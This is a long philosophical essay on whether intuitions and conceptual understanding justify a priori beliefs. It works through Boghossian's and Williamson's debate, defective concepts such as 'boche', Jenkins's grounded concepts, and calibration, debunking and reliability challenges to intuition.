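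One answer is that there is no such concept. When P is true and Q is false, the first rule requires "P tonk Q" to be true and the second requires it to be false, so no meaning of "tonk" could make both rules safe.

That answer doesn't work for "boche", an old slur for Germans. On an account that Michael Dummett made well known, people who use the word infer "he is boche" from "he is German", and "he is cruel" from "he is boche". People did use the word and understood each other, but having the concept surely didn't entitle them to conclude that a German stranger was cruel.

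Boghossian therefore restricted his principle to *non-defective* concepts. Wright (2023) explains in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori* that a concept is non-defective, roughly, if a person can have it without holding any additional defeasible belief about the world. "Boche" fails this test because its users have to believe that Germans are cruel. A more careful speaker could adopt only the rule that *if* Germans are cruel, they are boche. Nobody could adopt a similar conditional rule for "if", because the rule would itself use "if".

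The restriction excludes the slur for a good reason, but it is harder to apply to other words. One example is the principle that if you take one bean away from a heap, you still have a heap. Applied often enough, it implies that a single bean is a heap. Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, mentions the common view that accepting this kind of principle is part of understanding vague words, even though the principle must be false. If so, either "heap" is defective, along with a great many ordinary words, or a non-defective concept can entitle people to accept a falsehood. Boghossian could choose the second option, since entitlements can be fallible. But then knowing that "if" is non-defective gives us little assurance that modus ponens is valid.

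Wright also raises the case of a dog, from an ancient story attributed to the Stoic Chrysippus, that follows its prey to a place where three roads meet, sniffs two of them, and runs down the third without sniffing. If the dog reasons well, Boghossian seems committed to saying that it has the concept *or*. Wright then asks why, once we know that some concepts are defective, a responsible person shouldn't have to check her own. A child who learned "boche" from her parents may have had no more reason to examine it than we have to examine "if".

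His remaining question, which is the most serious, is whether the man's inference transfers support from the schedule and the calendar to the conclusion that Argerich is playing, as a good inference should. Showing that he did nothing irresponsible does not answer it.

### Peter, Stephen and the vixens

Williamson rejects the first step of Boghossian's argument by denying that understanding a word ever requires a person to accept a particular sentence or inference.

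Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson gave a well-known defence of the opposing view. Suppose someone says his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic. We wouldn't believe him, but we could be persuaded if the child came in and explained it. If he says instead that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means this literally, Grice and Strawson think we should conclude that he doesn't know what the words mean. Williamson replies that the speaker may just have a foolish theory. He might think that some three-year-olds are adults, and blame their slow development on polluted water.

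In Williamson's simplest examples, two people reject the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and he believes that there are no vixens. Stephen thinks that "vixen" is vague and that there could be borderline vixens. On his theory, a sentence that applies a vague word to a borderline case is neither true nor false, so he concludes that the general sentence isn't true either.

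Both men use "every" and "vixen" in ordinary conversation as everyone else does. They have made mistakes in logic, or at least adopted unusual theories of it, but looking up the words wouldn't correct them. If they can understand this sentence and still reject it, it is hard to think of a sentence that everyone who understands it must accept.

The logician Vann McGee argued that modus ponens is not always valid, using the US presidential election of 1980 as an example. Polls before the election showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. McGee pointed out that it was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But it wasn't reasonable to conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely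 to. Most logicians disagree with McGee about modus ponens, but they don't doubt that he understands "if".

### Losing the inclination to infer

Boghossian replies that understanding requires only that a person find certain inferences *primitively compelling*, a term he takes from Peacocke. This means they strike her as compelling when she considers them on their own, apart from her theories. McGee may still find modus ponens compelling in the election case, much as Bealer still finds the naive truth schema intuitive.

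Williamson then imagines an expert who rejects the step from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple" for theoretical reasons, and who gradually loses any inclination to make it. She remembers how the inclination felt and can predict what other people will infer. In Boghossian and Williamson's *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again* (2020), he compares this to a novice in mathematics who gradually stops being tempted by a certain kind of mistake, without losing a concept.

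Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, calls the expert Vanna and asks why she no longer feels inclined to infer. If her theory is the only reason, she may still find the inference compelling on its own, so she is no counterexample. If she instead says she has no idea why anyone would find it compelling, apart from indoctrination, Boghossian doubts that she still means *and* by "and". Her expertise doesn't settle the matter, since Einstein was an expert too and his theory gave "simultaneous" a new meaning. Boghossian also thinks that Vanna's theories are what persuade us that she understands "and". If they weren't, we should be able to imagine a child who learns the word perfectly but has never seen any plausibility in the inference, and he doesn't think we can.

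The example of the child counts against the idea that understanding has nothing to do with what people find compelling. It counts less against the case of Vanna, because she used "and" normally for years and the child never did. Davidson thought a person's behaviour might leave some questions open, and whether Vanna has changed her mind or her concept looks like one of them.

Even if Boghossian is right about Vanna, he has shown only that people who understand "and" feel a certain inclination. Many people feel a similar inclination to accept naive comprehension, which is false. So he still has to explain why only some of these inclinations give us an entitlement, and for that he needs the notion of a non-defective concept or a better one.

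Paolo Casalegno described a different kind of counterexample. A disability prevents a woman from making any inferences, but she can look at a scene and correctly report that the box is red and the book is blue. She seems to know what "and" means. Boghossian answers that she lacks an expert's full mastery, and that it is hard to imagine a similar case for "if", since we can't see conditionals the way we see boxes and books. He also suggests that there may be several ways to master a concept, so that what is a priori for one person may not be for another. This concedes a lot, because logic was supposed to be a priori for everyone who understands it.

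Basis accounts have an easier answer to Williamson. Suppose someone in New York sees a fox clearly but believes that the city has no foxes, only dogs bred to look like them. She has good visual evidence that it is a fox, but her theory keeps her from using it. Similarly, Boghossian can say that Peter's understanding gives him a reason to accept the sentence about vixens, but that he misses this reason because of his theory.

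### Understanding without a required belief

Wright thinks Boghossian conceded too much by looking for a disposition at all. A person who knows how people use "boche" may find the word repulsive and have no inclination to use it. Wright holds that understanding a concept means knowing how to use it correctly, whether or not one wants to. People who share a language should normally follow its rules unless they have a reason to opt out, such as a moral objection to a slur or McGee's objection to modus ponens. So a person who reasons by modus ponens without such a reason does nothing wrong. This account avoids Williamson's counterexamples, but as Wright stresses, it shows only that she isn't irresponsible.

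Wikforss agrees with Williamson that a competent speaker need not accept any particular sentence, but denies that understanding is independent of belief. She points out that each of his examples includes a story that makes sense of the speaker's odd opinion. Without such a story, someone who gave no reasons for questioning whether vixens are female foxes, and who questioned every related claim too, would not seem to understand "vixen" at all.

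Wikforss uses Tyler Burge's example of someone who says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast. If he has been taken in by a quack who sells orangutan juice as a miracle cure, he may mean what he says. Otherwise he is probably talking about orange juice. Which interpretation is right depends on his other beliefs, not on whether he accepts one special sentence. Williamson says shared beliefs are just a practical aid to communication. If so, it should be possible to be unorthodox about everything and still understand the language, but Wikforss finds no reason to believe that.

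Her account of understanding is more plausible than Williamson's or Boghossian's, because it explains both why Peter understands "vixen" and why the man at breakfast probably doesn't mean orangutans. But it doesn't help anyone who wants understanding to justify particular beliefs. If a speaker needs only enough ordinary beliefs about vixens to understand the word, she could give up any one of them and still understand it. Many of those beliefs, such as that vixens have fur, are also plainly empirical.

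### What understanding leaves out

By 2020 Boghossian had concluded that understanding explains only some a priori justification. He still thinks it explains our belief that squares have four sides. But verdicts about unusual cases don't seem to follow from any definition that people grasp. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many people think it is permissible to divert it onto a track where it will kill one, but wrong to stop it by pushing a large man off a bridge. Someone may be sure of both verdicts without knowing what principle connects them.

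A person's understanding can't justify such a verdict by supplying a premise from which she infers it. Sosa can say that her reliable ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is enough to justify the verdict. Boghossian rejects reliabilism and wants a justification that she can recognise from her own point of view. He thinks her understanding can provide one only by giving her an intuition. So even some Basis accounts, which he once hoped would make intuitions unnecessary, need them.

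In *Intuitions and the Understanding*, Boghossian also argues that understanding the concepts *red* and *green* can't explain how we know that the colours exclude each other. A person can have either concept without the other, so neither concept can include the exclusion of the other colour. Having both concepts is just having each of them, so he concludes that someone who has both needs a further act of insight to see this exclusion.

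This argument overlooks the possibility that the concept *red* includes a general rule against combining red with any other colour, without mentioning green. The rule would need an exception for shades of red, since a crimson surface is also red. Someone who later acquired the concept *green*, and recognised that green isn't a shade of red, could then work out that nothing is both. Similarly, a person can combine the concepts of a quadrilateral and of an angle to learn something that neither contains. BonJour and C. I. Lewis would disagree about whether our concept of red really includes such a rule.

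Boghossian also considers whether a tacit theory could play the role he assigns to intuitions. Suppose readers deny that Smith knows because they tacitly hold a theory on which he doesn't. Many of them also explicitly held the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, so we would then need to explain why they gave up the explicit theory and kept the tacit one. In physics we keep the explicit theory instead. Harman noticed that people tend to assume a bomb dropped from a moving plane falls straight down, but when physicists tell us it keeps moving forward as it falls, we don't conclude that physics is mistaken.

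Kornblith has a reasonable answer. Observations such as film of a falling bomb support the explicit theory, but no comparable observations supported the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. That theory was largely an attempt to summarise how people already judged cases, so it was sensible to revise it when it didn't fit those judgments. Boghossian also objects that a tacit theory of knowledge would contain claims about what people ought to believe, and that understanding can't justify those claims either.

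### The argument from "wrong"

He makes this point with moral claims, adapting an argument by the English philosopher G. E. Moore. The argument runs as follows:

1. To call an act wrong is to express moral disapproval of it and to claim that it merits such disapproval. Anyone with the concept *wrong* can accept this much.
2. This minimal concept doesn't determine which acts are wrong. So if understanding alone justifies the belief that it is wrong to hurt babies for fun, the concept must also contain a view about which acts are wrong.
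3. Suppose that someone's concept does contain such a view. She can still sensibly ask whether it is the *correct* concept, meaning whether the acts it covers really merit disapproval.
4. If so, having the concept does not by itself justify her in believing that they do.
5. So understanding alone does not justify beliefs about which acts are wrong.
6. Some of these beliefs are nevertheless justified a priori, so something else must justify them. Boghossian thinks that intuitions do.

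By contrast, it makes no sense to ask whether someone's concept of a quadrilateral is correct about how many sides quadrilaterals have, because someone whose concept requires five sides has a different concept.

The openness of the question isn't enough to support the step from 3 to 4. Someone who sees a red tomato can sensibly ask whether it really is red, even though her experience justifies her in believing that it is. Likewise, a person can have the intuition that pushing the man is wrong and sensibly ask whether it really is. If an open question showed that concepts can't justify moral beliefs, it would also show that intuitions can't.

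The comparison with "boche" makes a better case for step 4. A person whose concept of wrongness already covers certain acts infers from a description of an act that it merits disapproval, just as people who used "boche" inferred from a man's nationality that he was cruel. We think the first inference is sometimes good and the second is always bad, but both follow the rules of the concepts involved. So something other than having the concept must explain the difference. Boghossian's restriction to non-defective concepts doesn't explain it, because a concept of wrongness that contains moral views seems to involve the sort of additional belief he wanted to exclude.

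The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply to Boghossian. Someone who knows only that wrong acts merit disapproval may understand *wrong* superficially, whereas a deep understanding includes recognising clear examples, such as torturing children for fun. Similarly, someone who knows only that opium has a power to make people sleepy understands superficially why it does so, and she understands more deeply if she knows how its chemicals affect the brain.

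As the entry notes, moral philosophers presumably understand *wrong* as deeply as anyone, but their intuitions about particular acts sometimes differ. Boghossian says that philosophers' theories can affect their intuitions, and a defender of deep understanding could say the same. A worse problem is telling who has deep understanding. Two people who disagree about whether to push the man can each say that the other understands wrongness only superficially, and we can't settle this without first finding out whether pushing him is wrong. The comparison with opium makes the difficulty clearer, because scientists learned how opium works by studying brains, not by understanding the word better. Bealer's notion of determinate possession raises a similar problem.

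Step 6 is open to doubt too. A moral sceptic denies that such beliefs are justified, and Harman would trace them to a tacit moral outlook. But if the earlier steps are right, anyone who thinks these beliefs are justified a priori needs a source of justification beyond concepts. Boghossian also doubts that understanding alone can justify the verdict about Smith in Gettier's case, because he thinks *knowledge* is probably a normative concept.

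### Crimson things and red books

Williamson thinks we need neither special intuitions nor special entitlements, because people judge imagined cases with the skills they use for real ones. A reader of Gettier imagines Smith and uses her everyday ability to tell who knows what. Her verdict is about knowledge, not her concept of it, and can itself be knowledge if her ability is good enough.

To argue that the a priori is not an important category, he compares the claim that all crimson things are red with the claim that all recent volumes of *Who's Who*, a British reference book, are red. Suppose a man has learned to recognise red things, crimson things and recent volumes of *Who's Who* separately, by seeing examples, and has never considered how they are related. He judges the first claim by picturing something crimson and the second by picturing a recent volume of *Who's Who*, and each time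 he sees that the thing would be red. Philosophers usually call the first claim a priori and the second empirical, but the man used the same skill for both and did not have to recall any particular thing he had seen.

In another of his pairs, a woman has learned to judge distances by eye in inches, and separately in centimetres, but doesn't know how to convert between them. By picturing marks on a surface, she judges that two marks nine inches apart would be at least nineteen centimetres apart. In the same way, she judges that such marks would be further apart than an ant's front and back legs. Only the first judgment would traditionally count as a priori.

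According to Williamson, experience here trains the skill that people exercise. It does more than give them the concepts involved, though it doesn't serve as evidence in the usual way. If he is right, the standard definition of a priori justification is incomplete, because it mentions only the experience needed to acquire concepts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we don't always rely on pictures, since the woman could learn that an inch is 2.54 centimetres and calculate that nine inches are 22.86 centimetres. It also points out that picturing an ant may show that its legs *are* less than nine inches apart, but not that they must be, since we can imagine giant ants. But a claim can be necessary without being a priori, as the example of water and H2O suggests. So Williamson can accept the difference and deny that it shows there are two kinds of justification.

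A stronger reply draws on a suggestion by Boghossian in Boghossian and Williamson's *Debating the A Priori* (2020). He classifies justification by the mental state that provides it, and counts imagination as a priori only when it is "empirically unconstrained". When the man pictures a volume of *Who's Who*, he has to give it the colour such books have, which he has learned by seeing them. That picture would be out of date if the publisher switched to blue covers, whereas nothing a paint manufacturer did could make his picture of crimson out of date in that way.

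This restores a difference for the colour claim, but the verdict about Smith is harder to place. A reader's sense of who counts as knowing may depend on years of seeing people rely on good and bad information. Williamson's account fits that case well, and for the same reason it gives rationalists little support.

Williamson also presses Boghossian to explain why intuitions should provide *a priori* justification. He imagines someone who is invited to Donald Trump's birthday party and immediately has the intuition that she shouldn't accept. How to answer the invitation is not an a priori matter. Boghossian replies that the example is unrealistic, because people don't usually have direct moral intuitions about particular individuals. Presumably she is relying on what she has heard about Trump. But if beliefs from experience can shape an intuition without her noticing, she can't be sure by introspection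 that they haven't shaped her intuition about Smith.

### Concepts that fit the world

Boghossian has to connect having a concept with being right about the world. Carrie Jenkins, in her book *Grounding Concepts* (2008), proposes that experience makes this connection. Her main example is arithmetic. She thinks that the truths of arithmetic hold independently of us and that we can know them by examining our concepts, because of how we came to have those concepts:

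1. Our senses respond to the structure of the world, and what they deliver shapes our basic concepts.
2. Some concepts therefore fit that structure, and it is no accident that they do. Jenkins calls these concepts *grounded*.
3. When we examine grounded concepts, we can discover how they are related, for example that *seven plus five* and *twelve* go together.
4. Since the concepts fit the world, what we discover about them also tells us about the world.

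On Jenkins's view, our concepts are like an accurate map, and experience did the surveying.

The idea that concepts can be grounded explains defective concepts better than Boghossian's restriction does. Prejudice, rather than contact with Germans who were all cruel, shaped the concept *boche*, so people who examined the concept could learn only about the prejudice. Grounding also explains how an inference could pass on evidence instead of merely being blameless. If the concept *if* is grounded, the rules we find in it fit how things are.

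But a person can't tell by reflection alone whether her concept is grounded. Jenkins doesn't require her to, since the concept only has to fit the world, and to fit it because of experience. To find out which of her intuitions to trust, she has to investigate where her concepts came from.

Usefulness is also weak evidence of fit. The concept of simultaneity that people had before Einstein served them well for thousands of years. Experience had shaped it, but only experience of things moving much more slowly than light. Jenkins can say that the concept succeeded because it fitted the world approximately. But someone who examined it would still have drawn a false conclusion about what must be so, and could not have found the error by examining the concept further.

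If Jenkins's account works, it is unclear whether it leaves our knowledge a priori. Jenkins thinks that arithmetic can be both a priori, because we can work out a sum without further observations, and empirical, because our concepts owe their epistemic standing to the senses. On the usual definition of the a priori, the experience that gives us a concept doesn't count as evidence. For Jenkins, though, that experience also helps to explain why we are justified, which leads to the objection about foxes. If contact with foxes gave us the concept of a fox, and concepts that arise in this way fit the world, then having the concept would seem to guarantee that foxes exist.

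Jenkins's proposal comes closer than Boghossian's to reconciling the two views. If she is right, intuitions express our concepts and can also support beliefs about the things those concepts represent. But the support comes from past experience, so her account fits Kornblith's view better than BonJour's. It is also hard to extend to morality, since slave owners' long experience of slavery often did not correct their concept of justice.

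## Calibration and explanation as tests of intuition

If Jenkins is right, a person has to find out where her concepts came from to know which of her intuitions to trust. Other philosophers have made related demands and concluded that intuitions tell us, at most, about our own minds. Robert Cummins asks for an independent check on intuition. Harman and Goldman argue that we can explain why people have intuitions without supposing that the intuitions are true. Benacerraf and Field ask how we could be reliable about things that never affect us.

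### Galileo's telescope

When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins thinks the right response was to point it at objects of known size, shape and colour, and see how it distorted them. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) observes that philosophers adjust theories to fit intuitions much as scientists adjust theories to fit observations. But a theory built in this way is only as credible as the observations behind it, and nobody has tested intuition as Galileo tested his telescope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the argument roughly as follows:

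1. A person is justified in relying on a source of evidence only if she has independent justification for believing that it is reliable.
2. We have no independent justification for believing that intuition is reliable.
3. So we are not justified in relying on intuition.

To test intuitions about knowledge, someone would need a set of cases for which she already had the right answers. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, reports Cummins's argument that these answers can't come from intuition, even the intuitions of experts, which nobody has tested either. Cases on which everyone already agrees are no use, because everyone would pass. The answers would have to come from a well-developed theory of knowledge that doesn't depend on intuitions. But anyone who had such a theory could use it to settle her questions about knowledge directly, so she could calibrate her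 intuitions only when she no longer needed them. Cummins concludes that intuition is "epistemologically useless".

Perception fails this test too. An optician checks a patient's eyesight with a chart, but he has to see the chart himself. If another optician has tested his eyes, she relied on her own. Galileo also needed his eyes to find out how large his test objects were. If step 1 were true, we could never begin to justify any belief, including the scientific beliefs that Cummins does not want to give up.

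Brian Weatherson points out that our senses, unlike intuition, can check each other. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight. Irikefe replies that touch needs calibration as much as sight does, so checking one against the other is like testing a platinum thermometer against an untested mercury one. But if two untested thermometers work in different ways and agree day after day, we have some reason to trust both, since they would be unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Intuition has little support of this kind, because no other sense can confirm that Smith lacks knowledge.

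So Cummins's demand is too strong, but he is right to worry about how few independent tests intuition has passed. Talbot (2009), in *Psychology and the Use of Intuitions in Philosophy*, adds that we know when our senses are likely to mislead us, for example when we are very tired or looking at something far away. We can name only a few topics, such as infinite sets, on which intuition is likely to mislead us. Ernest Sosa had argued that people were entitled to trust their senses long before they understood how perception works. That is true, but even then they could tell that they saw badly in some conditions, such as at dusk.

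### Testing part of the range

We can sometimes test an instrument on a few cases and use a theory of how it works to extend the result to others. Weinberg, Crowley, Gonnerman and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, think Cummins overlooked this possibility. They conclude that philosophers have no good way to do this for intuition at present, though they might find one. Galileo also needed to extend his results to new cases. Edouard Machery notes that Galileo had tested the telescope on towers and other objects on earth but not on lunar mountains, and that opponents such as Martin Horky exploited this.

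Irikefe thinks philosophers can already take this step. We constantly judge who knows what in everyday life, and he argues that we use the same ability when we read about imagined cases. He expects it to work for "mundane" cases, meaning ones that could easily happen given how the world is. Winning a lottery is mundane, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. An example that isn't mundane is one where rays from outer space give someone a brain lesion that makes him believe, correctly, that he has a brain lesion. Irikefe leaves it to experiments to settle whether our judgements about any particular case are reliable.

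Everyday success doesn't test the part of the ability that matters most in Gettier's case, although Smith's situation is mundane enough to make this defence of the verdict look promising. Everyday life mainly tests whether we can tell who is *right*. Suppose a woman judges that her colleague knows where the keys are, and then finds them where he said. This confirms that he had a true belief, but Smith has one as well. Over time she may learn that her colleague is usually well informed, but company presidents and careful counts of coins, which Smith relied on, are usually good sources too. Nothing that happens to her would show whether she is right to deny knowledge to someone whose well-supported belief is true by luck.

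### Harman's burning cat

A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of why she thinks so includes a proton. Now suppose that someone sees children pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it, and immediately judges that what they are doing is wrong. According to Harman, we can explain her judgement by mentioning the children, the fire and the moral views she already held. We don't have to add that the act really *was* wrong. Pust (2001), in *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions*, reconstructs the argument as follows:

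1. Apart from claims that report her own judgements, a person is justified in believing only claims that are part of the best explanation of why she makes the judgements she does.
2. Moral claims are not part of that explanation.
3. So nobody is justified in believing moral claims.

Harman allows that a moral principle might explain why burning the cat is wrong, but denies that it helps to explain why anyone *thinks* it is wrong.

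Goldman extends this approach to metaphysics. One example is the principle that a heap is still a heap after you remove one bean. Goldman suggests that we tend to sort things into two groups with nothing in between, and to put things that differ only slightly into the same group. These habits would explain why the principle is so tempting, whether or not it is true. He offers similar explanations, which he admits are speculative, of our intuitions about how a person or object lasts through time. Pust points out that an argument of this form would also threaten our beliefs about knowledge and justification.

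Nicholas Sturgeon rejects step 2. He argues that if the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something else, and the onlooker would not have condemned it, so the wrongness does help to explain her judgement. Pust replies that she judges *this* act to be wrong, so we should hold the act fixed and ask what she would have thought if it had been permissible. That supposition makes little sense if acts that are otherwise exactly alike can't differ morally. The problem is clearer for imagined cases, because what the surgeon does is part of his story, and changing it would give us a different story.

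### A principle that fails its own test

Pust therefore attacks step 1. Its defenders could say that it is intuitively obvious, or that it fits our intuitions about which beliefs are justified. But many people don't find it obvious, especially once they see what follows from it. And while it may fit our beliefs about protons, the belief that if not-not-P then P seems at least as well justified, and it is hard to see how the truth of that belief could be needed to explain anyone's judgements. Both defences also treat what seems true as evidence for something other than our own psychology, which step 1 forbids.

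Suppose she simply believes step 1, without an argument. Step 1 is a claim about when beliefs are justified, and we can apparently explain everyone's judgements without assuming that it is true. So by its own standard, she isn't justified in believing it. Like Bealer's argument against Quine, this doesn't show that step 1 is false.

Earlenbaugh and Molyneux reply that a sceptic may borrow her opponent's methods, as Hume said in defence of sceptics about reason. If intuition supports a principle on which intuition is worthless, people who trust intuition have a problem. This is a legitimate way to argue, but it works only if the principle *is* intuitive. Pust adds that even if the principle had some appeal, our many intuitions that particular non-empirical beliefs are justified would count against it. Pust's answer is convincing because step 1 rules out so much.

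A weaker principle is harder to dismiss. Goldman once tentatively suggested that if we can fully explain an intuition without supposing it true, there is a presumption against it. Some recent philosophers similarly say that such an explanation can remove justification a person already had. Suppose a man learns that someone gave him a pill that makes people believe their neighbours are thieves. He should stop believing that his neighbour is a thief unless he has other evidence. Nearly everyone would agree, so a defender of intuition can't say that this verdict is unintuitive.

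Pust thinks the weaker principle also undermines itself, since we can give a psychological explanation of its appeal too. But that creates only a presumption against the principle, and someone might say that the principle overcomes it by fitting so many clear cases. A rationalist can then say the same about the principle that if not-not-P then P.

Learning about the pill is so damaging because the pill would have produced the belief whether or not the neighbour was a thief. The same is hard to say of many philosophical intuitions. We can't easily say, for example, that we would think nothing is red and green all over whether or not this was true, because it apparently could not have been false.

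### Being right about what never affects us

In 1973 Benacerraf argued that if numbers are abstract objects, it is hard to see how anyone could know about them, since they don't cause our beliefs. He favoured a causal theory of knowledge, which most philosophers now reject. Field's version from 1989 does without any theory of knowledge. He starts from the fact that our mathematical beliefs are supposed to match the mathematical facts. If it seems impossible in principle to explain the match, he says, this tends to undermine those beliefs, whatever initial reasons we had for them. When applied to intuition, the argument runs as follows:

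1. If we have good reason to think that nothing explains why our intuitions are reliable, we are not justified in believing things on the basis of them.
2. We have good reason to think that nothing explains this.
3. So we are not justified in believing things on the basis of our intuitions.

In *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?*, Schechter (2018) explains why the match between our beliefs and the facts calls for an explanation. If a coin landed heads on every prime-numbered toss out of a thousand, and tails on all the others, we would suspect that someone was manipulating it. Paul Horwich objects that we expect an explanation of our reliability about non-physical facts only because we wrongly model them on physical ones. In response, Schechter imagines a man who claims to know by intuition about the social customs of undetectable, immaterial gremlins. We could fairly ask how he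 could have come to be right about them, and it would be absurd for him to reply that gremlins aren't physical. We want to explain a pattern in people's beliefs, and beliefs are part of the empirical world.

Schechter (2010), in *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic*, argues that logic raises the difficulty too, although it has no obvious objects of its own, so the difficulty doesn't come from the strangeness of numbers. It arises when the truth doesn't depend on us and only a few of the possible views about it are correct. There seem to be four ways to explain our reliability about a subject: the facts influence our beliefs, our beliefs or practices determine the facts, something else influences both, or we would have been right whatever we believed. Kornblith can use the first to explain our reliability about knowledge, since he thinks we learn about it from experience.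 C. I. Lewis can use the second for logic. BonJour and Bealer can't easily use any of them.

### Does necessity make the explanation easy?

Rationalists can reply that most of the truths they care about are necessary. David Lewis wrote that believing a necessary truth is "an infallible method of being right". Pust later developed a similar idea, starting from the thought that psychologists may one day explain why we have the intuitions we do. If we are also justified in thinking that what we intuit is necessarily true, we can conclude that people with these intuitions were bound to be right. Harper quotes him in *Philosophical Intuitions and the Need for an Explanation* as saying that the reliability "comes for free". Baras (2017), in *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable*, also defends the possibility of an explanation. According to Schechter, Baras thinks it is enough to cite conditions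 that made the match between beliefs and facts highly probable.

Schechter and Harper think this test is too easy to pass. Harper borrows BonJour's reliable clairvoyant, Norman, but makes him merely lucky. Norman says that 137 + 286 = 423 because he unconsciously loves the number 423 and answers with it whenever a sum seems to come to about 400. We can explain why he gave that answer, and the sum could not have been different, but this gives us no reason to trust his next answer.

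Pust could answer that Norman's habit isn't reliable, so there is no reliability to explain. A different example avoids this problem. Suppose a machine that picks digits at random prints a hundred long sums with answers, all of them correct, and a student memorises them. We can explain why she believes each answer, since she read it on the list, and each is necessarily true, so it follows that her beliefs are true. But we would still want to know why the list was right, and we would doubt that the machine was really random. It could easily have printed wrong answers, even though the correct answers could not have been different. Likewise, people's intuitions about what is possible perhaps could have been different, even if the truth about it could not.

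Pust thinks it is unclear whether there could be creatures whose intuitions generally contradicted ours, and Bealer's theory implies that such creatures would not fully understand the concepts involved. But then we need to explain why *we* are the ones who understand them, and Bealer's theory doesn't. So Schechter is right that the necessity of what we believe doesn't explain why we came to believe it rather than something false.

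### Where an explanation is available

Schechter is more optimistic about logic. He distinguishes the question of how a mental capacity works reliably from the question of how we came to have a reliable one. For vision, we can answer the first question by describing light, eyes and nerves, and the second by appealing to natural selection. For deduction, he thinks the first question has a simple answer. We follow rules that can't lead from truths to falsehoods, so we don't need any contact with a realm of logical facts. Natural selection could then help to explain why we follow good rules. Someone who knew that a lion was in one of two caves, saw that it wasn't in the first, and concluded that the second was safe would have been less likely to survive and reproduce. Schechter offers his evolutionary account only to show that such an explanation is possible.

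Jack Woods has argued that elementary logic and mathematics don't need this defence. We use both when we decide which explanation is best, so an argument for giving them up would undermine its own premises. Schechter replies that we could respond to the challenge by concluding that logic depends on us, rather than by giving it up. That conclusion would fit C. I. Lewis's view, though he would still have to answer Quine's regress.

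An evolutionary account is much less promising for metaphysics. Harper cites Ned Markosian, who thinks there is good a priori evidence that everything is ultimately made of things without parts, even if the empirical evidence doesn't support this. It is hard to see how being right about that could have helped anyone survive, and Harper doubts that the partless things cause our intuitions about them. The same doubt applies to the intuition that zombies are possible. Field's challenge is therefore much more serious for some intuitions than for others.

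Sharon Street's 2006 evolutionary argument applies a related challenge to morality. Natural selection favoured moral attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, so if moral truths are independent of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our attitudes matched them. Some philosophers answer with a "third factor" that connects our attitudes to the moral truths. For David Enoch, this factor is that survival is usually good. Selection gave us attitudes that favour survival, so those attitudes tend to be correct. Knut Skarsaune gives a similar answer based on the goodness of pleasure.

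These replies use a moral belief to defend our moral beliefs. People brought up to revere their king could say that obeying him is good, that their upbringing taught them to value obedience, and that their values are therefore correct. Enoch can answer that we have to start from some moral beliefs, just as an optician has to start from what he can see. But his reply shows only that his moral outlook is compatible with its origins, and the king's subjects could say the same about theirs.

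### The same questions for the framework view

The mentalist version of the framework view does well on all three tests if we ask only whether intuitions match a person's concepts. Her concepts help to produce her intuitions, so the match is no coincidence, and the concepts are part of the best explanation of the intuitions. We can also check her intuitions independently, by watching how she classifies things when she isn't thinking about philosophy.

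*Intuitions*, Andow's review of a collection of essays, discusses a chapter in which Johnson and Nado complain that Goldman's account supports only claims about what is in a person's head. They propose that a person's word "knowledge" refers to whatever she would apply it to if she had all the relevant information. If her present intuitions are a good guide to what she would then say, most of them are true of knowledge itself. Andow objects that her answers might depend on the order in which she received the information. Full information might also lead her to abandon the concept, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off.

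Mentalists also have to explain why intuitions seem to be about more than concepts. They can do this fairly easily, since a reader who applies her concept of knowledge to Smith is thinking about Smith. It is harder to explain why some intuitions seem *necessary*. C. I. Lewis can explain this by saying that we are unwilling to call any surface both red and green all over. Mentalists can't just say that a concept produced the intuition, since we also use concepts when we have the intuition that an undermined house will fall, which doesn't seem necessary.

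Another problem is whether supporters of the framework view can argue for it without relying on intuitions about evidence and explanation. Harper thinks they can, provided they treat those intuitions as evidence about concepts. A sceptic asks whether beliefs based on metaphysical intuition fall under her concept of a justified belief, and finds that they don't. Her concept is part of the best explanation of this reaction, so even Harman's principle allows her to rely on it.

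This avoids self-defeat, but the sceptic has learned only that such beliefs are not justified *in her sense*. Harper admits that a rationalist whose concept of justification includes metaphysical intuition would be justified by his own standard, and that the two might just be using the word differently. He hopes to persuade the rationalist by pointing to the success of science, which relies on inference to the best explanation. But whether success is a good reason to trust a method isn't just a question about anyone's concept. If Harper treats it as one, the rationalist can again say that his concept is different. If Harper doesn't, he is relying on a judgement about evidence itself, which he told the sceptic not to do.

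Earlenbaugh and Molyneux respond differently. They think philosophers use intuitions to persuade each other rather than as evidence, by starting from premises that their readers are inclined to accept. They say the same about the intuitions behind their own argument. But then a reader who doesn't share those inclinations has no reason to accept their conclusion. Pust says he is no longer entirely satisfied with the mentalist defence of intuitions he wrote with Goldman.

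### Whether circular support for intuition is worse

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any defence of a basic source of evidence eventually relies on that source. If this is never acceptable, we can't defend perception or memory. If it is sometimes acceptable, we need a reason to rule it out for intuition. The entry adds that intuition has an advantage over perception, because intuitions can be about justification. It can seem true on reflection that intuitions justify beliefs, but looking at a tomato doesn't show that looking is a good way to form beliefs.

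This advantage is small. A crystal ball in which the words "Trust the ball" appeared would support itself too. Talbot points out that even if intuitions were generally reliable, intuitions about intuition might be an exception. Harper observes that guesses and religious feelings also lack non-circular support, and we don't trust a source just because it lacks such support.

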